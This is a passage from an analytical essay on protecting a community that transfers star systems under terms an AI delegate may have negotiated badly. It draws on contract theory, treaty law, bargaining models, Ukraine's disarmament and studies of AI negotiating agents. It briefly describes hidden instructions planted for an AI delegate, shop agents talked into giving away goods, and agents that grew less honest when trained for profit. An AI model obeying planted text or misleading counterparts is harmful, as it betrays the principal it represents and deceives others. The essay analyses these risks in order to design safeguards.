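
That freedom can discourage both sides from investing in the deal. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) describes a hypothetical contract under which Corning makes glass for Apple's phones. After signing, each company can invest $5. Apple's investment raises the value of the glass from $32 to $40, and Corning's cuts its production cost from $16 to $10. If both invest, the deal is worth $20, which is $40 minus the $10 production cost and the $10 invested. If neither does, it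 is worth $32 − $16 = $16.

Suppose the companies renegotiate the price after investing, and split any gain equally. Corning spends $5 to save $6 but keeps only $3 of the saving. Apple spends $5 to add $8 and keeps $4. Both expect this, so neither invests, and the deal is worth $4 less even though nobody has broken the contract. Economists call this the hold-up problem. B would face it if it had to rebuild its factories to do without the practice. Once B had rebuilt them, A could announce that 100 systems was too many. If B expected this, it might never start rebuilding.

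Reopening a deal can also be extortion. Holden and Malani mention James Gandolfini, the star of *The Sopranos*, who threatened partway through production to stop filming unless HBO doubled his pay of $400,000 an episode. HBO agreed because a halt in filming would have cost it more.

Courts would like to allow honest corrections and refuse extortion, but they often can't tell them apart. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*, a company took fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska to work the season for $50 each, plus two cents a salmon. Once there, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100, and the company agreed. The dispute over the extra pay went to court, where the fishermen won at trial and the company won on appeal in 1902. The legal scholar Debora Threedy later found evidence for both explanations. The fishermen may honestly have thought the company's nets were inadequate.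 They also seem to have discovered only on arrival that other crews were earning twice as much. Holden and Malani count this as a sign of hold-up, but it is also what one would expect if the fishermen had agreed to bad terms by mistake.

### Designing the procedure

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey replied in 1994 that the parties can design the renegotiation itself. Holden and Malani apply their method to the glass contract. Corning gets a fallback, the right to deliver five-sixths of the order for $23.33. Apple gets all the bargaining power. It makes a single offer, and Corning must either accept it or use the fallback.

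Apple will offer just enough to match the fallback, so Corning's profit depends only on the fallback's value. If Corning has invested, its profit is $23.33 − (5/6 × $10) − $5 = $10. If it has not, its profit is $23.33 − (5/6 × $16) = $10. Corning therefore breaks even on its investment, and a slightly larger fallback order would make it prefer to invest. Apple pays $25 for the full order and keeps all $8 that its own investment adds, so it invests too. The deal is worth $20 again, and each company gets $10.

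The method fails if the parties can escape the procedure. If Apple could make a second offer after Corning refused the first, they would start haggling again. The parties also need to know what each investment costs and how much it adds, or they cannot set the fallback correctly. Holden and Malani acknowledge that such mechanisms are rare in practice.

They propose writing the penalties into smart contracts, programs on a shared digital ledger that run automatically and that courts cannot easily stop. (Both had consulted for a startup in this field, and Malani was advising a blockchain company.) But a program that nobody can stop would hold A to flawed terms as firmly as to good ones.

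### What B will agree to give back

Even a perfect renegotiation procedure starts from the existing contract. Suppose A owes B 100 systems, each worth 1 unit to either side, in return for an abstention that costs B 10 units. A's delegate thought the abstention was worth 150 units to A, but it is worth only 4. Under this contract, A will lose 96 units and B will gain 90.

Suppose A has not yet handed over any systems and has all the bargaining power. The best A can do is release B from its promise and hand over 90 systems instead of 100. B is no worse off, and A loses 90 instead of 96. The 6 units saved are the waste from an abstention that would have harmed B more than it benefited A. The other 90 units are a gift to B, which has no reason to give them up. If the abstention were worth 40 to A, there would be no waste to remove, and A could not recover any of the 60 units it stood to lose.

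A therefore needs a way to leave without B's agreement. Choi and Triantis (2025), in *Designing Contract Modification*, suggest setting damages for breach below the other side's full loss, so that a threat to break the contract is credible. They combine this with a duty to bargain over changes in good faith, which limits hold-up, and argue that this is why long-term commercial contracts often contain both.

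If A could leave by giving B 20 systems, it would lose 20 units from the flawed deal instead of 96. The fee would also make it harder for A to abuse the right to leave. When A expects to gain from the deal, B has little reason to believe A would give up 20 systems to escape it. But A could also use the exit if a sound deal turned out badly, so B would want something in return for allowing it.

A should negotiate this exit before signing. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, courts are reluctant to enforce changes that merely redistribute the gains from a contract, and a correction to flawed terms may do that.

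### Programs that renegotiate before they act

AI delegates might be able to renegotiate before either side acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which each principal submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action.

In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first principal gets 3 points from slot 1 and 1 point from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1 point. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody gets any points. Each principal may expect the other to give way and so submit a program that always chooses that principal's favorite slot, in which case the meeting never happens.

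A renegotiation program keeps this stubborn program as its default but first works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1 point instead of none.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the renegotiation step never lowers a principal's expected payoff if the principal is certain that the other program won't punish willingness to renegotiate. This assumption excludes a case that a principal might worry about, in which a rival bargains harder against a program that is willing to settle.

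The two programs still have to propose the same improvement, which is another bargaining problem. In a more elaborate version, each program lists the outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. A rule fixed in advance then picks an outcome that is on both lists. Under similar assumptions, each principal is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making somebody worse off. In the meeting game, this is 1 point each. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each of them 2 points on average, but the theory does not guarantee that result.

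This guarantee could be worth very little to A and B. Suppose B's abstention is worth 100 systems to A, B loses the equivalent of 40 by abstaining, and every possible deal has A giving B between 40 and 100. If the delegates' demands clash, the two communities will fight, and each will lose the equivalent of 30. Each community gains 0 from its worst efficient deal, so the guarantee would spare them the fight but could still leave them without a deal.

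DiGiovanni and colleagues call their framework idealised. The programs must read each other's code precisely, recognise the renegotiation procedure in it, and always finish running. The principals must also know what every outcome is worth to each side, an assumption that fails when a delegate has misunderstood its principal. If the abstention were worth only 10 to A, a delegate that valued it at 100 might give up 60 systems for it, believing this was better than the fight. A would then lose 50 units instead of the 30 it would have lost in the fight.

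### Error, fraud and corruption in treaty law

Annulment does not need B's consent, and its baseline is the position A would have been in without a deal, so A could in principle recover the whole loss. The main rules for agreements between governments are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980.

| Ground | What A would have to show | Main obstacle |
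|---|---|---|
| Error (Article 48) | A wrongly assumed that some fact or situation existed when it signed, and this was an essential basis of its consent | The claim fails if A contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it |
| Fraud (Article 49) | B's fraudulent conduct induced A to sign | A must prove deceit, and B's silence may not be enough |
| Corruption (Article 50) | B obtained A's consent by corrupting A's representative, directly or indirectly | A bribe from an outsider with no link to B does not count |

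The rule on error fits flawed terms poorly, because the available information that should have made A reject them also gives a state reason to suspect an error. If A's own archive held the survey that would have warned it, A would probably lose. A might also struggle if its delegate had misread A's values or bargained badly, because neither is clearly a mistake about a fact.

Fraud and corruption have no such exception, so even a careless A could annul the deal if B had lied to its delegate or bribed it. If B had hidden instructions to A's AI delegate in the documents it sent, A could argue that this was fraud or that it amounted to corrupting a representative. The drafters were thinking of human diplomats, and nobody knows how a court would treat the corruption argument.

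A delegate may also ignore its orders. Under Article 47, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that its representative exceeded a specific limit on their authority only if it told the other side about the limit before the representative consented. If A secretly told its delegate to give up no more than 40 systems and the delegate gave up 100, A would still be bound. Telling B about the limit would protect A, but B would then know that it could ask for 40. A could announce a somewhat higher limit, such as 60, and privately give its delegate the lower one.

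A valid claim may still go unresolved. A must notify B, and if B objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they fail, either side can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding. For claims of error, fraud or corruption, the Convention gives neither side a right to take the other to court.

### The temple of Preah Vihear

In 1904 France, which then governed Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the border between Cambodia and Siam in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. French officers mapped the border at Siam's request, and Siam received copies of the map in 1908. The map put the ancient temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, but Thailand later argued that the temple was on the Thai side of the true watershed.

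Siam did not object to the map at the time. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for 15 more copies. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him with the French flag flying. A survey in 1934 and 1935 found that the map departed from the watershed, but Thailand went on using maps that showed the temple in Cambodia.

Thailand later posted guards at the temple, and Cambodia, by then independent, took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In 1962 the Court found by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodian territory. It held that Siam had accepted the map by its conduct, so it did not decide where the watershed ran. It also rejected Thailand's plea of error. The Court said that a party cannot rely on an error that it contributed to, could have avoided, or had reason to suspect, and that the Siamese officials who saw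 the map were well qualified to check it. Judge Percy Spender, who dissented, thought the Court had given Cambodia land that belonged to Thailand under the treaty.

Almost any error could have been avoided, so this test left very little room for the remedy. The Convention's drafters dropped the part about avoidable errors and kept the other two. But under Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that knows the relevant facts still loses the right to plead error, fraud or corruption if it then agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as though it accepts it, which can include staying silent.

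This rule prevents a state from discovering a flaw, staying silent while the treaty works in its favor, and voiding it later when it becomes inconvenient. But the rule also makes a staged transfer risky for A. If A's reviewers find a flaw after the third tranche and A hands over the fourth on schedule to avoid a quarrel, B can argue that A has accepted the terms. A should protest in writing as soon as it learns of the flaw, and stop the next tranche if the agreement lets it.

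### Mistake and regret

Error, fraud and corruption concern the making of a treaty, while Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers fundamental changes of circumstances afterwards. A state may withdraw because of such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

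These conditions are hard to meet. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary later argued that politics, the project's economics and environmental knowledge had all changed since then. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that these changes did not transform the obligations radically enough.

A state cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary. The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, feared that without this exception a government could reopen a border whenever it thought conditions had changed enough, which would cause dangerous friction. The Commission meant the exception to cover treaties that hand over territory as well as those that draw a line, so A's agreement would probably fall within it. In that case, A would have no claim under Article 62 if a better telescope later revealed richer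 systems.

The boundary exception does not apply to error or fraud. If B had forged the survey A relied on, A could still challenge the transfer, however stable the new border had become.

### A judge from the future

National courts can release people from contracts for mistake, duress or gross unfairness, but Forethought notes that poor judgment alone is not enough. It proposes a broader remedy for early deals about the future. The parties would agree in advance that the deal is void if a later AI model decides it was poorly conceived when they made it. Forethought expects wisdom and understanding to grow quickly as AI advances, so the later model should be able to recognise mistakes that nobody involved could see at the time.

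The parties would first have to agree on a judge. For bets on moral questions, Forethought suggests choosing a model from a developer that both sides roughly trust, settling the question and the date in advance, and requiring the model to pass tests of fairness and rigor. It admits that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. If A's delegate also handles that negotiation, whatever led it to accept flawed terms could lead it to accept a bad judge. The delegate might agree to a model that B knows to be sympathetic to B's side, or to a question that covers only whether B kept its promises. A should leave the choice of judge and question to people who had no part in the bargaining.

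The judge also has to distinguish a mistake from bad luck, and may already know how the deal turned out. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought uses the episode to show that people may not understand what a claim on future wealth is worth. Some sellers probably had no idea what they were selling, and a fair judge might void those sales. Others may have understood but needed the money for food, because hyperinflation was destroying their savings. Both kinds of sale would look equally foolish ten years later, so the outcome would not help a judge tell them apart.

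A small hindsight bias could make most of the judge's annulments wrong. Suppose that 10 deals in 100 have flawed terms and that 45 of the 90 sound deals turn out badly through bad luck. If the judge voids 60 percent of the flawed deals and 20 percent of the unlucky ones, it voids six flawed deals and nine sound ones. In those nine, parties in B's position would lose what they had fairly bargained for.

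The parties could reduce this bias by sealing a record of the evidence on the day they sign and asking the judge to consider nothing else. The record would have to include A's own archive, or the judge might miss what the delegate failed to read. A future model serving as judge may still have learned about the outcome in training. To test whether knowing an outcome affects its verdicts, the parties could show it invented deals, presenting each one twice with the same record but a different outcome.

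### What is left to restore

If a treaty is void, Article 69 of the Convention lets each side require the other to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. B would have to return the systems it could return. A might have to compensate B, probably with money, for the years in which B abstained. If B had obtained the treaty by fraud or corruption, only A could demand restoration.

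The words "as far as possible" matter most for systems that B has already used up. Acts that B performed in good faith before A challenged the treaty do not become unlawful merely because the treaty was void, so A may have no wrongful act on which to base a claim for compensation if B was honest. If B committed fraud, A could argue that the fraud itself was wrongful and demand payment for whatever B cannot return.

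A later ruling may be wiser, but it can save fewer resources. Suppose A transfers ten systems a year to B, and the model they agreed on as judge rules once, on a date fixed in advance. The next table assumes that later models are much better at recognising flawed terms, and that B cannot return the systems it has received.

| When the model rules | Chance that it recognises the flaw | Systems already gone | Expected exposure |
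|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 tranches | 30% | 20 | 76% |
| After 5 tranches | 60% | 50 | 70% |
| After 9 tranches | 90% | 90 | 91% |

The most capable judge helps least because only ten systems are left when it rules. If a custodian held all 100 until that ruling, expected exposure would fall from 91 to 10 percent. But B would have to wait nine years and accept that a model nobody had yet built could then cancel the deal.

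## Concessions that shift the balance of power

A correct ruling saves A's remaining systems only if A can hold on to them. The earlier calculation of a safe step size also assumed that neither side grew stronger during the exchange. If each tranche gives B more factories and launch sites, B may be able to seize the rest by the time A finds a mistake.

### Fearon's model

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each round, the first state announces a new division, and the second either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates the loser. The first state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so if the second state gives up territory in one round, it is more likely to lose a war in the next.

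Suppose B holds 60 of the 100 settled systems in another region and A holds 40. B makes the demands and, for simplicity, can ask for a fraction of a system. Both sides value the next round at 0.8 times the current one, and a war would harm A as much as losing the use of 20 systems for one round. Suppose also that B would win a war 70 percent of the time with 60 systems, and that each system gained or lost shifts that chance by two percentage points.

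One system held for one round is worth 1 unit. Holding the whole region forever is worth 500, so fighting now is worth 0.3 × 500 − 20 = 130 to A. If B demands 1.6 more systems and A accepts, A keeps 38.4 this round and can still fight in the next, when fighting will be worth about 114.4. Accepting is therefore worth 38.4 + 0.8 × 114.4, or about 130, the same as fighting now, so A has no reason to fight over 1.6 systems. But the concession raises B's odds of winning to 73 percent, and in the next round B can demand another 1.7.

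The table follows B's holdings in this case, and in a second case where each system shifts the odds by only half a point.

| Round | Two points per system, B starts with 60 | Half a point per system, B starts with 30 | Half a point per system, B starts with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| 4 | 67 | 44 | 69 |
| 6 | 72 | 49 | 65 |
| 8 | 100 | 51 | 63 |
| 20 | | 57 | 59 |

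When each system shifts the odds by two points, A's losses accelerate. After six rounds B would win a war 95 percent of the time, and A gives up everything it has left within two more rounds. If B had started with fewer than 46 systems, systems would have passed from B to A until A held nearly everything.

When each system shifts the odds by half a point, B's holdings move toward 58 whether they start above or below it. A side that has lost systems keeps most of its strength and has less to lose by fighting, so it is harder to force into further concessions. If B holds 80 systems, it has to give some back to keep A from attacking. The stable division favors B slightly because B makes all the offers.

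In Fearon's formula, each round multiplies the distance between B's holding and the balance point by b/(1 − δ + δb), where b is the number of points by which a system shifts the odds and δ is the discount factor. The two cases divide at b = 1, with the distance growing when b is higher and shrinking when it is lower. Here the factor is 1.11 for two points and 0.83 for half a point.

B's demands are smaller when territory brings power, because A knows that each concession will lead to more demands. If B's odds stayed at 60 percent whatever it held, B would demand four more systems at once and then stop. If each system shifts the odds by one point, B can demand only 0.8 of a system per round, but it keeps making demands until A has no systems left.

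### Why the stronger side cannot promise to stop

No war occurs in these sequences, because B can always find a demand just small enough for A to accept. Fearon shows that this can fail if territory comes in indivisible pieces, or if a small gain produces a sudden jump in strength. In one of his examples, a river separates two capitals, and a state that gets a foothold on the far bank can overrun the other. The state about to lose its bank may prefer to fight, even though both would be better off if its rival could take the foothold and commit to going no further.

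Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same difficulty behind several explanations of war. A side that expects to become stronger must concede enough now to prevent its rival from attacking, but it cannot commit to keep making those concessions once it is stronger. In Powell's model, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one round than the two sides would save by avoiding a war. If fighting would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake and both sides are very patient, war follows when one side's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points in one round.

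Dividing a transfer therefore has two opposite effects. Suppose a block of systems would raise B's odds by 40 points, and A would fight rather than let B have the whole block at once. If the block were transferred in four steps of ten points, no single step would be large enough to cause a war in this way. The smaller steps make peace easier to keep, but A can also go through the losing sequence in the table without ever having a good moment to resist.

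### Salami tactics

Thomas Schelling called this kind of gradual encroachment "salami tactics". He compared it to a child who, told not to go in the water, dips in his feet, then stands up, then wades. In Fearon's model, each concession weakens the side that makes it. Some recent models produce similar behavior even when the concessions don't change the balance of power.

In the preliminary draft *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, Gieczewski (2023) considers what a party reveals by accepting a poor offer. Suppose A will break off relations if B demands more than a certain amount each year. B knows only that this limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60. B's best single demand is 30, which A will accept three times out of four.

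Once A has accepted, B knows that the limit is at least 30 and may be tempted to ask for more. But a demand of 33 has a 10 percent chance of ending the relationship, so it brings B an average of 29.7 that year instead of 30. The economist Jean Tirole proved in 2016 that, in a model of this kind, the party making demands should repeat its first one.

Gieczewski shows that a little unpredictability can reverse this result. Suppose A's limit also moves up or down by as much as 1 each year, and B can't see the change. B can now safely demand 29. If B demands 29.1, A will refuse only if its usual limit is very close to 30 and that year's change is close to the largest possible drop. The chance of this is about one in 12,000, so the extra 0.1 is worth the risk. Each time A accepts, B can rule out a few more of the lowest possible limits and demands a little more, until it eventually asks for too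 much and A leaves.

This result is clearest if A thinks only about the current year. If A looks ahead, it can sometimes deter small increases by treating one as a sign of worse to come. A mistaken delegate adds a danger, because B learns what the delegate will accept, which may be more than A would tolerate.

A may also be unable to see exactly how much B is taking. In Wolitzky (2022), *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, one side makes a claim and the other, the responder, gets only an imperfect reading of its size. If the game is repeated and both sides see sufficiently accurate readings, the responder can deter excessive claims by setting a threshold and fighting whenever a reading exceeds it. The threat is credible because if the responder didn't fight, the claimant would see that deterrence had broken down. If only the responder sees the readings, this reason to fight disappears, and Wolitzky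 finds that a broad class of strategies cannot deter the claimant at all. Observers at B's launch sites should therefore report to A and B at the same time.

### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state could also calm its rival by giving up some of its own strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this possibility to a two-round model in which shifts in power would otherwise cause a war. If the two sides can divide military capabilities as well as territory, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift. B, the rising state, could receive a valuable block of systems and scrap enough warships to keep its odds from rising by more than A can accept. This is more reliable than a promise of restraint, because B will be weaker when the next round begins.

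Governments have made bargains like this. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped existing and half-built ships that would have helped it overtake the British navy. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German production of two materials essential to war under a common authority. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided part of Poland among themselves, and Austria's share compensated it for Russia's victories over Turkey. Poland lost territory in this bargain but was not one of the parties it was meant to reassure.

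Chadefaux identifies several conditions that can make the remedy fail:

- The parties can't hand over some kinds of strength, such as military experience, or divide others finely enough. A state's first nuclear weapon may change the odds all at once.
- The same asset may provide both wealth and power. The parties can then still end up at war if the rising side cares less about the future, because it won't give up enough now to make up for its rival's later weakness.
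- A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor also becomes weaker against others.
- Leaders may face opposition at home, and their successors may rearm.

Star systems provide wealth and power together, so A and B would need to limit something else. They could limit B's stock of long-range probes and launchers, since B could destroy some of them before receiving a tranche and still enjoy the systems it received. But B might refuse if a third community also threatened it.

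### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It was larger than those of Britain, France and China combined, according to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*. Ukraine's talks with Russia about removing the weapons appeared to break down in September 1993, and the United States then joined the talks (Pifer, *The Trilateral Process*, 2011). The three countries' presidents signed the Trilateral Statement on January 14, 1994.

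Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply Ukraine's nuclear power stations with fuel containing low-enriched uranium equivalent to the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, as Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* explains. The deliveries were to be simultaneous. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million to help dismantle missiles and other equipment, and had committed almost $400 million to Ukraine by the end of April 1996, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*.

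This part of the agreement, in which Ukraine sent warheads to Russia in return for fuel, went fairly smoothly. The last train carrying warheads reached Russia on June 1, 1996. Ukraine could have stopped the trains if Russia had stopped sending fuel partway through, so neither side had to risk much at any one time.

The security assurances worked differently. On December 5, 1994, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, except in self-defense or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. None promised to defend Ukraine, and the memorandum set no penalty for a breach.

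Russia could complete its deliveries of reactor fuel in instalments, but it had to keep its promise to respect Ukraine's borders indefinitely. After June 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has claimed that the Budapest Memorandum only barred Russia from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, though the text also covers borders and the use of force.

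A longer schedule would probably not have prevented this. Almost 18 years passed between the last train and the seizure of Crimea, and neither Russia nor the United States would have accepted a transfer that lasted that long.

### Could Ukraine have used them?

People still disagree about how much power Ukraine gave up. Those who think it gave up little point out that Moscow controlled the launch codes. The leaders of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had also agreed to keep the weapons under a joint command until they were eliminated, according to Russia in Global Affairs' *The crisis of the nuclear nonproliferation regime*. On this view, Ukraine exchanged weapons it could not fire or easily maintain for fuel, aid and better relations with the West.

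Others emphasise that the warheads were on Ukrainian soil and that Ukraine had experienced missile engineers and a large missile factory. Given enough time, Ukraine might have bypassed the codes or made new weapons from the nuclear material. But it had no industry to service warheads, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because nobody else would reliably protect it from Russia. Nobody tested whether Ukraine could have gained control, so the later invasions do not settle the question.

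How Fearon's model applies depends on whether Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons. If it could never have used them, the transfer barely changed the military odds, and Russia's advantage came mainly from its larger forces. If it could have gained control, some trainloads of warheads may have mattered much more than others. A few dozen usable warheads might have deterred Russia almost as well as the full strategic arsenal of about 1,900, so Ukraine could have sent most of them away with little loss of security and lost its deterrent with the last few. Matching fuel to uranium made the trade fair by weight of material but did not account for this loss of power.

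Russia broke the agreement by invading, but that does not by itself show that the terms were flawed. Ukraine had asked for stronger guarantees and failed to get them, so its negotiators knew that the assurances were weak. Refusing the deal could have brought isolation and a confrontation with both Washington and Moscow. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, called the outcome a "win-win-win solution" in 2009. That was a reasonable judgment of the exchange of warheads for fuel and aid, but the most important test of the assurances came later.

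### When A should transfer in stages

Staging protects A better than transferring everything at once if A can defend the systems it still holds. The earlier measure of exposure counts only the systems A has transferred, so it is too low if B can seize the rest when A stops transferring them.

Suppose A plans to transfer 100 systems in ten equal tranches under flawed terms. Each check has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw, and B tries to seize the remaining systems as soon as A stops. B's chance of success starts at zero and rises with each system it receives. The next table compares staging with handing over all 100 systems immediately, and with a custodian who keeps them all secure until A has completed nine reviews.

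| Schedule | A's expected loss if each system adds 0.2 points to B's chance | If each adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once, immediately | 100 systems | 100 systems |
| Ten tranches | 36 | 63 |
| All 100 held, then released together | 4 | 4 |

Without any seizure, the expected loss from ten tranches would be 32 systems. Staging therefore works almost as well as before if B gains strength slowly. If B gains strength quickly, staging loses much of its value, and a single late transfer is much safer because B gets no stronger while A is still checking. But A would need to be sure that it could coexist with a B that had suddenly gained 100 systems.

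If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, B would struggle to take one that A had settled. But the 100 systems are empty, and A's claim alone would not stop a probe. B could reach the remaining systems first and then use the same defensive advantage to keep A out.

A should therefore put a defensible outpost in each system it still holds before transferring the first tranche. If A can do that, staging the transfer is reasonable, starting with the systems that would add least to B's ability to launch probes. If only legal title protects the rest, A should keep all 100 systems with a custodian who can stop B's launches, and release none until the reviews are complete.

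## How far these designs protect against a mistaken or manipulated delegate

Suppose A has found a way to secure the systems it has not yet handed over. Dividing the transfer into tranches then protects A from a bad delegate if four things are true:

1. The flaw in the terms comes to light before most of the systems are gone.
2. Somebody who has not fallen for the same error or trick as the delegate looks for it.
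3. Stopping costs A less than continuing.
4. The systems A still holds are worth saving.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four were.

### Project Deal

People may not notice that a delegate has served them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods such as a snowboard.

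The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. The same person bought a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

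Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), without knowing which model had acted for them. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both sets of results, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

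This small market is evidence that people sometimes overlook a disadvantage of about an eighth of the price, even with other results in front of them, but not that they would overlook a large one. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, nobody was trying to cheat them, and few people would study a $3 difference closely. The comparison also included only 28 people, a sample that would usually fail to reveal a preference for the stronger agent's results even if two-thirds of people had one.

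A poor price also doesn't necessarily mean the deal was flawed, since the owner of the bicycle may have been happy to get $38 for it. But the participants could compare their results with those of three parallel markets. A would have no such comparison, because it would sell its claim only once and nobody knows the going rate for a star system. If A's only check is whether its members feel satisfied, the chance of finding a flaw could be close to zero.

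### How AI delegates lose money

Studies with simulated goods can identify bad deals more precisely. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. These terms were clearly flawed, because the agents had the formulas to calculate their profit.

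Strong models avoided outright losses but could still bargain poorly. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to strong models from other companies, while Google's kept 48 percent. Among models from the same company, the more capable one tended to get more, as in Project Deal. This pattern was not reliable between companies, so A can't assume that the most capable delegate will get the best terms.

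Some agents bargain less hard when they have more to spend. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it. Some paid more than the listed retail price, often after telling the seller their budget. Compared with negotiations where both agents were strong, sellers with weak agents earned up to 14 percent less, and buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2 percent more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is another reason to be cautious about telling B how many systems A's delegate may give up.

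An agent that resists manipulation can still choose carelessly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every manipulation the researchers tried, but in some conditions it always accepted the first proposal it received, without waiting to compare it with others. All the models favored first proposals, which gave businesses that answered quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

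Some agents are easy to manipulate. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, describes how an adversary could get a model to accept unfavorable terms by writing messages that exploit its susceptibility to anchoring or misleading framing. But the models tested in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) resisted obvious attempts to exploit a contract, though the paper recommends more research on attackers who adapt.

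An agent that misleads its counterpart does not always get the better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents bargained over groceries, and in some trials only one agent knew both sides' limit prices. That agent usually misled the other, and the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. Even so, the uninformed side got 58 to 70 percent of the gains, apparently because it opened with extreme offers and the informed agent conceded towards them.

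This is only partly reassuring. The prices always allowed a deal that helped both sides, so the experiment provides little evidence about how delegates behave when they should walk away. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to make more money, the agents became better bargainers and less honest. B would have good reason to train its negotiator the same way.

### Flaws that nobody can find

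For ten equal tranches, with a 30 percent chance that each check finds the flaw, the earlier formula gave an exposure of 32 percent. With the same numbers, A has an 83 percent chance of stopping while it still has at least half its systems. This assumes that someone could eventually find the flaw.

Suppose instead that a share u of flaws can never be found during the transfer, perhaps because the evidence is in B's private records. A then loses everything in those cases, and the formula becomes

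expected exposure = u + (1 − u)(1 − (1 − d)^N) / (Nd),

where N and d mean the same as before, except that d now applies only to flaws that somebody can find.

| Share of flaws that nobody can find (u) | Exposure with ten tranches and d = 0.3 | Exposure if every check finds every other flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% |

If half of all flaws are undetectable, A's expected exposure is 66 percent, and its chance of stopping with at least half its systems falls to 42 percent. Better checks and smaller tranches help only with detectable flaws, so they can never bring expected exposure below u.

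A long run of clean reviews is also less reassuring when some flaws are undetectable. Suppose A initially sees a 30 percent chance that the terms are flawed. Nine clean reviews would reduce that to less than 2 percent if every flaw were detectable, but only to 18 percent if half were undetectable.

Nobody has measured u for agreements of this kind. It is probably low for errors in arithmetic and much higher for secrets that B is trying to keep. A could lower it before signing by demanding access to B's records, which may contain the evidence needed to detect a hidden flaw.

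### Reviewers who share the mistake

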